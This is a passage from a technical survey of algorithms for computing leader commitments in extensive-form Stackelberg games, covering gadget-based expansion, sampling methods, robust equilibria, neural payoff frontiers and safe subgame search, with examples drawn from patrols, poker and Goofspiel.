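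A gadget gives the leader more power than she has in the full game, where the follower also has choices in that part of the tree. The small game's value is therefore an upper bound on the full game's value. If the solution gives some probability to a gadget, the algorithm opens it one level further and solves again. Once the solution uses no gadgets, the leader could also play it in the full game, so its value cannot exceed the full game's value and the two must be equal.

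This proof needs one more rule. Whenever the algorithm opens a position where the follower moves, it must also open every position that he cannot tell apart from it. Suppose the leader secretly goes east or west, and the follower then chooses up or down without knowing where she is:

| | Up (leader, follower) | Down (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| East | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
| West | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

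If the leader goes east or west with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between up and down. He chooses up under the tie rule, and her expected payoff is 5. Her payoff from going west is always 0, so an algorithm that expands only the parts of the game it uses never expands west. It then finds that the follower answers east with down, and returns a value of 1 instead of 5.

The rule makes the exact method expand much of the game tree, so Černý and colleagues dropped it in the version they tested. They also simplified the gadgets and slightly lowered the leader's payoffs in them, which makes the solver less likely to use them. They tested this version on Flip It, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of the machines in a small computer network. With five rounds and four machines, the game has about 11 million positions.

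With the smallest reduction in payoffs, the median error was zero. In games where the players saw their scores after each round, the final program was less than an eighth of the full size. With the largest reduction, it was under 3% of the full size on one network, and the defender's median loss was 6.4%.

A smaller program did not always save much time. In the version where players learned nothing during the game, the algorithm opened only a few gadgets at a time on that network and had to solve many programs in a row.

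Černý and colleagues measured these errors against exact solutions from the 2016 method, which therefore also solved games with about 11 million positions. Those games are still much smaller than the eight-step patrol with tracks, where the ranger's strategy alone needs about 56 million variables.

### Sampling the follower's plans

In *Double-oracle sampling method for Stackelberg Equilibrium approximation in general-sum extensive-form games*, Karwowski and Mańdziuk (2019) sample the follower's plans instead of using linear programs. Their method draws one complete plan for the follower and looks for the leader's best strategy among those that make this plan his best response. It records her payoff and then draws another plan, favouring those similar to the ones that gave her high payoffs. Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from Go programs, guides the draws.

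The method searches for the leader's strategy in small steps. In the threat example, suppose it draws *a* and starts with a leader who always plays *c*. The follower prefers *b*, which gives him 2, to *a*, which gives him 1, so the method shifts probability from *c* to *d* until he no longer prefers *b*. When he has no better plan than the one drawn, the method shifts the leader's probabilities towards whatever gives her a higher payoff, then checks again whether he has a better plan.

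Karwowski and Mańdziuk compared this method with the three earlier ones on patrol games, with a limit of 200 hours per game. It was the slowest on small games, but at around 10 million positions it finished every game of the two kinds set in a warehouse. The faster of two versions of the 2018 method solved 23 games of one kind and 13 of the other, and the exact methods ran out of time on nearly all of these games. The sampled strategies gave the leader a payoff close to the optimum wherever the optimum was known, and a higher payoff than the 2018 method on the larger games.

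The methods differed even more in memory use. The sampling method handled a game with a billion positions in 8 gigabytes, while the methods that use linear programs began to run out of memory at 10 million positions, even with 256 gigabytes.

However, it gives no guarantee about the quality of its answer, and in the largest games nobody knows how far that answer is from the best one. It also has to list all the follower's plans from time to time to check whether he has a better plan. It therefore suits games in which several patrol units face an intruder with few options, but would not suit those in which a poacher can react to many different signs of the rangers.

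### Followers who err or look only a few moves ahead

All these methods assume that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and that the follower responds perfectly. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* drops the first assumption by allowing each of the follower's payoffs to lie anywhere in a range. For each of his actions, a mixed-integer program computes the highest and lowest payoff the action could give him. If the ranges of two actions overlap, he might choose either, and the leader plans for the one that is worse for her.

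In a search game with 88,000 positions, the intruder gets a payoff of 3, 5 or 10 depending on which target he reaches. The table shows what the leader earns when the intruder's true payoffs differ from her estimates.

| Width of the range she allows for | Payoff she expects | Worst payoff found, errors up to 1 | Worst payoff found, errors up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
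| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A range of width 2 protects the leader when her estimates are off by up to 1 in either direction. If the errors reach 2, she does worse with that range than if she had ignored uncertainty. A range of width 4 protects her against both sizes of error, but lowers her payoff by 0.175 when her estimates are right. Allowing for uncertainty also takes longer to compute. A game with 194,000 positions took 40 seconds to solve without a range and up to 27 minutes with one.

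The same work covers a follower who looks only a few moves ahead and roughly estimates the value of the positions there. The program needs a separate set of value constraints for each of his decisions, because he may later act differently from how he now expects to. In a small poker game, a leader who knew the follower's estimates almost exactly won 1.35 per hand when he looked one move ahead and 0.67 when he looked two moves ahead. When she had to allow for large errors in her knowledge of his estimates, she won nothing in either case.

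Players' mistakes require a different correction. In the threat example, some commitments earn the leader the same amount if the follower never errs, but different amounts if he plays *b* by accident. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* defines a solution in which the leader must play well even at positions that only a mistake can reach. The paper's algorithm extends the method of Čermák and colleagues by giving every sequence a tiny minimum probability. These tiny probabilities require more precise arithmetic than standard solvers use, and the largest games the algorithm solved had only thousands of positions.

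### The enforceable payoff frontier

The curve that Letchford and Conitzer's algorithm keeps for each position, in games where both players see every move, is called the enforceable payoff frontier. For each payoff the follower might receive, the frontier gives the highest payoff that the leader can get at the same time. This is the frontier for the threat example:

| Follower's payoff | Leader's best payoff after *a* | Leader's best payoff after *b* | Whole game, no recommendations | Whole game, with recommendations |
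|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows are empty for the whole game because the follower can always get 1 by choosing *a*. With recommendations, the leader can average the two branches. For example, if she recommends *a* half the time and *b* followed by *c* the other half, she gets 3 and he gets 1.5. The frontier is then a straight line from 4 down to 2. Without recommendations, it drops from 4 to just above 1 as soon as he gets slightly more than 1.

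Ling and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate these frontiers in trees too large to write out. They compute the SEFCE because its frontiers have no jumps, so a network can describe them with a few points. The network takes a description of a position and returns eight points, joined by straight lines. To train it, they pick a position, estimate the frontiers one move later, combine these by the exact rule, and adjust the network so that its frontier for the first position matches the result.

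A small error in estimating the follower's payoffs can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. Suppose the follower can leave, which gives him 0 and the leader −10. To keep him, she plans for two equally likely outcomes. In the first, he gets −1 and she gets 10, and in the second, he gets 1 and she gets −1. Staying is then worth 0 to him on average, the same as leaving, so she expects him to stay and to earn 4.5 on average herself. But if the most he can actually get in the second outcome is 0.99, staying is worth −0.005 to him, so he leaves and she gets −10.

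Ling and colleagues avoid promises that the leader can't keep by limiting each estimated frontier to the range of payoffs that the follower can actually get at that position. The leader may also be able to keep a promise, but only by accepting a much lower payoff than the network predicts. To prevent this, they measure error by the largest gap between two frontiers, because an average would hide a large error in a narrow range. They found it easier to train the network with the sum of the squared gaps at the points where either frontier bends. That sum is never smaller than the square of the largest gap, so it also penalises promises of this second kind.

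If the largest gap is at most ε at every position, the leader's payoff is provably within 2*D*ε of the optimum, where *D* is the length of the longest path. If that path has 50 moves and the gap is 0.01, her payoff is at most 1 below the optimum. In the reported experiments, the gap was rarely small at every position, and training stopped after a fixed number of rounds. The proof also requires knowing exactly the lowest and highest payoffs the leader can give the follower at each position.

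The largest test, a game called Tantrum, has more than 10<sup>12</sup> positions. In each of 25 rounds, the follower can give in, which earns the leader 1 and costs him more than 1. If he refuses, she can do nothing or throw a tantrum that costs each of them 1. One tantrum costs him less than giving in, so she threatens tantrums in all the remaining rounds. If giving in costs him 5.1, the threat of losing 25 in total can make him give in 4.9 times on average. The network's strategy came close to that optimum.

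Tantrum has many positions but only about 50 different situations, because the same round repeats 25 times and payoffs add up. The 2024 method of Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, which merges identical situations, should therefore solve it exactly. In a harder test, two players gathered resources on a nine-by-nine grid for six rounds, and the situation depended on what they had already collected. The network's strategy did clearly better than that of a leader who ignored her influence on the follower, but the game tree was too large for Ling and colleagues to compute the optimum.

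The method does not extend directly to patrols in which rangers and poachers cannot see each other, because each frontier describes a single position, and a leader who cannot tell two positions apart has to play the same way at both.

The leader does not need a complete strategy, which would be impossible to write out for a trillion positions. She stores the network and the payoff she has promised the follower so far. At each move, she uses the network to estimate the frontiers one step ahead, then picks the mix of moves that gives her the highest payoff while keeping her promise.

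## When is it worth computing further during play?

A leader who stores a neural network and a promise still does a little computing at every move, but she can also do much more of the computing during play. In search, a player follows a strategy prepared beforehand, called the blueprint, until play reaches a smaller part of the game tree, called a subgame. She then computes a better strategy for that subgame and follows it to the end. This saves time because she solves only the subgame that play reaches. If a game has 1,000 subgames and each takes a minute to solve, she spends one minute instead of about 17 hours.

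Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, brought search to games with a leader and a follower. Their blueprint is typically the solution of a simplified version of the game. They define a subgame as a set of positions that play cannot leave once it enters, and that contains either all or none of each information set. If a ranger cannot tell whether a poacher went north or south, a subgame that contains one of these positions must also contain the other.

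### Safe search in poker

In games with hidden information, recomputing part of a strategy can make the whole strategy worse. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) shows this with rock-paper-scissors. A player picks a move, and a program then picks without seeing her choice. In equilibrium, she picks each move with equal probability. If the program recomputes its move assuming she does, all three moves have an expected payoff of 0, so it may settle on always playing rock. A player who expects this can switch to paper and win every time.

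Burch and colleagues found the first remedy that is safe, meaning that search is guaranteed to do no worse than the blueprint. They record how much each of the opponent's secret choices was worth to her against the blueprint, then solve a modified subgame in which she can take that amount instead of playing on. The program must therefore find a strategy that makes none of her choices worth more than before, and in rock-paper-scissors only the equal mix does that. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) improved the method and repeated it as play went on. The improved method became a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with 10<sup>161</sup> decision points.

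These guarantees hold for two-player zero-sum games, where the program only has to keep the opponent's payoffs from rising. A leader who wants to steer a follower also has to keep some of the follower's payoffs from falling.

### How search can hurt the leader

Ling and Brown give two small examples. In the first, chance sends the follower left or right with equal probability. The follower sees which way he was sent, then either leaves or enters a subgame. The leader's payoff is listed first.

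| Side | He leaves | He enters, blueprint | He enters, recomputed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Right | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the follower enters on the left and leaves on the right, and each player expects 1.5. Naive search assumes that he will keep doing this, so it looks for the plan that maximizes the leader's payoff when he enters on the left. The plan it finds raises her payoff there from 1 to 2, and she would expect 2 overall if he did not react.

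But the new plan gives the follower −1 on the left, so he leaves there, and 4 on the right, so he enters. The leader now gets 0 on the left and 1 on the right, or 0.5 on average, which is one point less than with the blueprint.

The follower can react to the new plan before seeing it if he knows how the leader will compute it. On a poster about the method, Ling and Brown compare him to someone who knows the leader's source code. Her real commitment is therefore the blueprint together with her rule for revising it. Once he has entered, she would like to take back the payoff of 1 that persuaded him to do so, just as the chip maker would have gained by cutting its output once its rival had given way.

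In the second example, the follower decides whether to leave or stay before chance picks one of two identical subgames. Leaving gives both players 0. In either subgame, the blueprint gives both players 1, while the recomputed plan gives the leader 2 and the follower −1.

| Subgames in which the leader recomputes | Leader, if he stays | Follower, if he stays | His choice | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
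| Neither | 1 | 1 | Stay | 1 |
| One | 1.5 | 0 | Stay, by the tie rule | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | −1 | Leave | 0 |

Play enters only one of the two subgames, so the leader recomputes only once. But the follower chooses before he knows which subgame it will be and expects her to recompute in either, so he responds as if she had recomputed in both. Brown and Sandholm make the same point about zero-sum poker.

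### Limits on the follower's payoffs

Ling and Brown's remedy keeps the follower on the path he takes under the blueprint. The leader first computes his best response to the blueprint and the value to him of each of his options. She then works down from the start of the tree, setting a minimum value for each option he should take and a maximum value for each option he should avoid. When play enters a subgame, she looks for the plan that gives her the highest payoff within the limits there.

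The next example uses their numbers and adds a poacher. He chooses between the river, worth 5 to him, and the ridge, worth 3. If he takes the river, he finds either mud or dry ground, which contribute 2 and 3 to the total of 5 after weighting by probability. On dry ground he can set snares, which contributes the 3, or walk on, which would contribute 2.5.

| Option or situation | Worth to him under the blueprint | Limit |
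|---|---|---|
| River | 5 | At least 3 |
| Mud | 2 | At least 1 |
| Dry ground | 3 | At least 2 |
| Dry ground, set snares | 3 | At least 2.5 |
| Dry ground, walk on | 2.5 | At most 2.5 |

The river can lose 2 points, called the slack, before the ridge becomes equally good. The leader may recompute on mud or on dry ground, so the two share the slack and each may lose 1 point. On dry ground, setting snares must also stay at least as good as walking on, which raises the lower limit there from 2 to 2.5.

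Guaranteeing the follower the same value in every subgame is convenient but not necessary. In the example with two identical subgames, the follower stays if he expects at least 0 on average, so the leader can guarantee him 0 in each, or 1 in one and −1 in the other.

The leader can still improve her payoff within these limits. In the same example, suppose that she can mix the blueprint with the recomputed plan and that each player gets the average of the two payoffs. With an equal mix in both subgames, the follower expects 0 and stays, and the leader gets 1.5. In the first example, the follower must expect at least 0 from entering on the left and at most 2 from entering on the right, and an equal mix meets both limits exactly. The follower behaves as before, and the leader expects 1.75 instead of 1.5.

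### Why the leader cannot do worse

The proof that this kind of search is safe starts from the fact that the blueprint meets every limit, so the leader can keep it in any subgame where she finds nothing better. A solver that starts from the blueprint returns a plan at least as good as the blueprint, even if it runs out of time.

Suppose the leader recomputes every subgame and each new plan meets its limits. At every decision before a subgame, the follower's old choice is still worth at least the limit, and the alternatives are worth at most that much. Sharing the slack ensures that this holds even if every payoff falls to its lower limit at once. The follower's old choices are therefore still a best response.

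If the follower makes the same choices outside the subgames as before, he enters each subgame with the same probability. The leader then gets at least as much in each subgame he enters and the same from endings outside the subgames, so her total cannot fall. If he has another best response, he chooses it only when it is at least as good for her, because he breaks ties in her favor.

The proof also shows that this kind of search cannot add a threat that works by changing the follower's first choice, because the limits exist to keep that choice the same. In the threat example, the leader earns 4 if she commits to punishing the follower for choosing *b*, and 2 otherwise. If the blueprint never punishes him, he chooses *b*, and she enters the subgame, finds nothing to improve, and gets 2. The blueprint must therefore already contain the important threats.

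### A smaller Stackelberg game

The leader can add the limits as constraints to the mixed-integer program that solves whole game trees. Ling and Brown also show how to build them into the subgame itself, so that it becomes an ordinary Stackelberg game. In the first example, the new game starts with chance sending the follower left or right, and he then gets an extra choice:

| Side | If he ends the game | If he continues into the subgame |
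|---|---|---|
| Left | Leader −∞, follower 0 | Both get their usual payoffs |
| Right | Leader 0, follower 2 | Leader −∞, follower gets his usual payoff |

If the leader's plan gave the follower less than 0 on the left, he would end the game there. If it gave him more than 2 on the right, he would continue. Either choice would cause her an unlimited loss, so her best commitment in the new game gives him at least 0 on the left and at most 2 on the right. The construction adapts one that Burch and colleagues used in poker, where the opponent could take a fixed amount instead of playing on. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that zero-sum games need only the upper limits.

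Any solver for Stackelberg games can handle the new game, including solvers that add strategies step by step. Better methods for solving games in advance therefore also improve search.

### Search against solving the whole game

Ling and Brown compared search with the 2015 mixed-integer program applied to the whole game. Both methods started from the blueprint and returned the best strategy they had found when time ran out. To measure the leader's payoff from search, Ling and Brown recomputed every subgame, combined the results and calculated the follower's best response to the combined strategy.

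The first test used random games with two stages. Both players choose an action in one payoff matrix, see the result, and then choose again in a second matrix drawn at random from a list. The blueprint is the best commitment for the first stage alone, followed by random play in the second. The table shows the leader's average payoff over ten games of each size.

| Actions in stage 1 | Tables in stage 2 | Actions in stage 2 | Blueprint | Search | Whole game |
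|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.295 | 1.447 | 1.478 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.168 | 1.618 | 1.619 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.173 | 1.670 | 1.313 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 1.376 | 1.872 | 1.407 |

The program for the whole game had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. It solved the small games exactly and did slightly better than search. At the largest size, it improved on the blueprint in only two of the ten games. Search never took more than 20 seconds for a subgame. These games somewhat favor search, because a blueprint that plays half the game at random is easy to improve.

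Goofspiel is a harder test. Two players each hold cards numbered 1 to *n* and secretly bid one for each of *n* prizes. The higher card wins the prize, and nobody gets it if the cards are equal, so both players gain by avoiding ties. The blueprint is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum version in which tied players share the prize.

| Cards | Method | Subgames | Time limit per solve | Leader's payoff |
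|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Blueprint | – | – | 3.02 |
| 4 | Search after two rounds | 1,728 | 5 seconds | 3.02 |
| 4 | Search after one round | 64 | 5 seconds | 3.07 |
| 4 | Whole game | – | 5 seconds | 4.06 |
| 4 | Whole game | – | 9 minutes | 4.23 |
| 5 | Blueprint | – | – | 5.03 |
| 5 | Search after two rounds | 8,000 | 100 seconds | 5.19 |
| 5 | Search after one round | 125 | 100 seconds | 5.29 |
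| 5 | Whole game | – | 2.8 hours | 5.03 |
| 5 | Whole game | – | 5 hours | 5.65 |

With four cards, search has little use because the whole game is small enough that solving it for five seconds earns the leader a point more. With five cards, search does better when less than five hours is available. It also used less than 5 GB of memory, while the program for the whole game needed more than 50 GB. But after five hours that program had gained 0.62 over the blueprint, more than twice as much as search. The blueprint comes from a zero-sum game, in which commitment has no value, so it is unlikely to contain the threats and promises that a leader needs. Search cannot add the ones that would change the follower's earlier moves.

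The third game was Leduc poker, a small version of Texas hold'em with two suits and two rounds of betting. The dealer keeps 10% of the winnings, which makes the game general-sum.

| Cards per suit | Blueprint | Search | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1738 | −0.1686 | −0.1335 |
| 4 | −0.1905 | −0.1862 | −0.1882 |
| 5 | −0.2028 | −0.2003 | −0.2028 |
| 6 | −0.1832 | −0.1780 | −0.1832 |
| 8 | −0.1670 | −0.1609 | Not solved |

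Search had up to 200 seconds per subgame, and the whole-game program had up to 5,000 seconds. With six cards per suit, writing out the program took an hour, and with eight cards it was still unfinished after three hours. Search improved on the blueprint every time, but it reduced the leader's losses by only 1 to 4%. In the smallest game, solving the whole tree reduced them by 23%, so a much larger improvement was possible than search achieved.

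Ling and Brown did not compare search with the newer methods that expand only part of the game tree. They explain that the 2018 method relies on a correlated equilibrium that is itself hard to compute in games with chance moves. Their comparison shows that search can outperform one exact method on large trees, but gives little evidence of how it compares with the best approximate methods.

### Looser limits

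The equal split of the slack is cautious because it assumes that every subgame will use its full share. Ling and Brown tried multiplying the slack by a constant. In the poacher's example, doubling it would let mud fall from 2 to 0 and dry ground from 3 to 1. If both fell that far, the river would be worth 1 and he would take the ridge. If only one did, the river would still be worth at least 3 and he would still choose it.

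| Slack multiplied by | Goofspiel, 5 cards | Leduc, 4 cards per suit |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, no search | 5.03 | −0.191 |
| 1 | 5.29 | −0.186 |
| 2 | 5.35 | −0.182 |
| 4 | 5.55 | −0.178 |
| 8 | 5.56 | −0.212 |
| 16 | 5.50 | −0.212 |

Moderate loosening helped in both games. In Goofspiel, it brought search close to the payoff that the whole-game program reached after five hours. In Leduc, a factor of 8 made search worse than the blueprint, so search was no longer safe. The leader can find out at what factor search becomes unsafe only by recomputing every subgame and working out the follower's response, as Ling and Brown did for the test.

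A second setting controls where the limit falls between the values of the follower's best and next-best options. In the first example, entering on the left is worth 1 to him and leaving is worth 0. A limit of 0 gives the leader the most freedom, but her plan can then make the two options equally good for him. Ling and Brown's implementation normally puts the limit halfway, at 0.5.

The difference matters if he makes mistakes. With the equal mix of plans, he is indifferent on both sides, and if he breaks both ties the wrong way, leaving on the left and entering on the right, the leader expects 0.25 instead of 1.75. With the halfway limits, she can use the recomputed plan only a quarter of the time and expects 1.625, but he would choose wrongly only if he overlooked a difference of 0.5 on the left or 1 on the right. That protection is worth the small loss of 0.125, given how often people in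 the laboratory games chose a worse target. The loss was larger in Leduc, where setting the limit close to the follower's best option gave the leader a payoff of −0.189, most of the way back to the blueprint's.

### Subgames the follower should avoid

The safety guarantee covers only a follower who responds perfectly. Ling and Brown's program weights each subgame by the probability that the follower enters it under the blueprint. If the follower should never enter a subgame, its weight is zero and all plans within the limits score equally. The program can therefore choose a plan that would give the leader a very low payoff if the follower entered by mistake.

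*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) studies a similar weakness in zero-sum games. The modified subgame that makes search safe usually has infinitely many solutions, which are equally good within that subgame but differ greatly when the program uses them in the full game. One solution may even be the blueprint itself, with all its mistakes. Kubíček and colleagues choose solutions that also play well in positions the opponent should not reach. In standard test games, this reduced the amount that a perfect opponent could win from the program, in the best case by more than half, with little extra computing. A leader could apply the same idea by choosing, among her equally good plans, the one that gives her the highest payoff if the follower errs.

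### Search with a mediator

*Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) extended search to games in which neither player commits. A mediator privately recommends moves to both players as play proceeds, and neither gains by disobeying. The space needed to describe all the recommendations grows with the square of the game tree's size. For a version of Battleship on a three-by-two grid, the mediator needs more than 100 million numbers.

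With search, the mediator starts from a blueprint and computes the remaining recommendations only for the subgame that play enters. The players need to know the method in advance, because they decide whether to obey before they know which subgame will follow. Ling and Fang therefore set lower limits on a player's payoff from obeying and upper limits on the payoff from disobeying. Their method is safe in that each player's incentive to disobey is either zero or no greater than under the blueprint. A stricter version also ensures that the players' total payoff does not fall. Both versions apply to two-player games without chance moves.

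In the Battleship tests, a player gained 1 point for sinking the other's ship and lost 2 if their own sank, so each sinking lowered the players' combined score by 1. The blueprint placed ships and fired at random. On six squares with three rounds of shots, the chance that a ship would sink after the first round was 44% under the blueprint. Recomputing the recommendations after that round lowered the chance to 28% and took at most 10 seconds per subgame. On three squares, recomputing made no difference. For games too large to store a complete plan, a second algorithm improves the recommendations in small steps and needs less than 2 GB of memory.

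### More than two players

A ranger may face several poachers who act independently. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, show why the zero-sum guarantee fails there. Suppose one player recomputes a plan, and the new plan moves a point from a second player to a third. The first player's payoff stays the same. The second player can recover at most the point she lost by changing her strategy, but that gives her a reason to change it, so the three are no longer in equilibrium.

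One solution is to check each new plan after computing it. The check finds each opponent's best response within the subgame and uses it to calculate an upper bound on how much more any player could gain by deviating. If the bound is too high, the player keeps the blueprint. On simplified poker games with three players, unchecked search was noticeably harmful in 80% of cases in one game and 12% in the other. The check let no harmful plans through, but it also rejected many harmless ones, accepting 86% of the plans from the standard method in one game and only 41% in the other. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for computing the plan.

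This result does not carry over directly to patrols. Li and Huang measure how far the players are from a Nash equilibrium, but a committed leader's strategy need not be a best response. Their bound also gets looser as the players' total payoff varies more, which it does in most security games. But the basic rule, which is to compute a new plan and keep the old one unless the new one passes a test, would suit a patrol force well.

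### Preparing a plan or searching in the field

A plan completed before play begins is easier to check than a method that searches during play. An agency can calculate the attacker's best response to the plan, show the schedules to its officers and rehearse them. Coast Guard crews, for example, could ask why no boat left at 4 a.m. because they had 60 days of schedules to look at. Checking a search method means running it in every subgame. For five-card Goofspiel with search after two rounds, this takes 8,000 solves of up to 100 seconds each, or up to about nine days on one computer. An agency with that much time could store the results and use them instead of searching during play.

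A complete plan is also easier for the follower to learn. A thief who watches an airport for months can see how often each terminal has dogs, but not what the police would compute in a situation that has never arisen. Ling and Brown assume that both players know all strategies and the algorithms behind them. Their limits partly relax this assumption, because the follower takes the same path to the subgame whether or not he expects the leader to recompute. Once there, however, he has to know the new plan to respond as the leader calculated. A poacher is unlikely to know a plan that a ranger's phone computed a minute ago.

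A leader may gain from naive search if the follower does not foresee it. In the first example, it earns her 2 if he does not foresee it and 0.5 if he does. It beats the blueprint only if the chance that he foresees it is below one in three, and it beats safe search with the equal mix only if that chance is below one in six. A patrol force that meets the same poachers every season should not assume that the chance is below even one in three.

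Safe search also requires computing the follower's best response to the blueprint across the whole game. This takes a single pass through the tree, which is much less work than finding the best commitment but impossible if the tree is too large. The neural networks of Ling and colleagues avoid this pass when it is easy to estimate the most and least that the leader can give the follower. Nearly all their computing is done in advance. In a test with new payoffs in each game, the network came close to the optimum in short games and fell further behind as the games got longer, though it still clearly beat a simple rule. The method could suit patrols whose targets change in value with the season, but it works only if both sides see every move.

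For patrols, the greatest difficulty may be finding a small subgame. In card games, public bids and face-up cards divide the tree into separate subgames. Rangers and poachers seldom see each other, so their information sets can link nearly all the positions possible at a given time, and the smallest subgame may be almost the whole remaining game.

An alarm at an airport terminal is more promising, because both sides know that it has gone off and only a few moves remain. But police there cannot wait even 20 seconds for a solver. With eight terminals and a few kinds of alarm, there may be few enough subgames to solve them all in advance under the same limits, and officers could then practise the responses. The plans for delayed transit officers in Los Angeles worked in much the same way.
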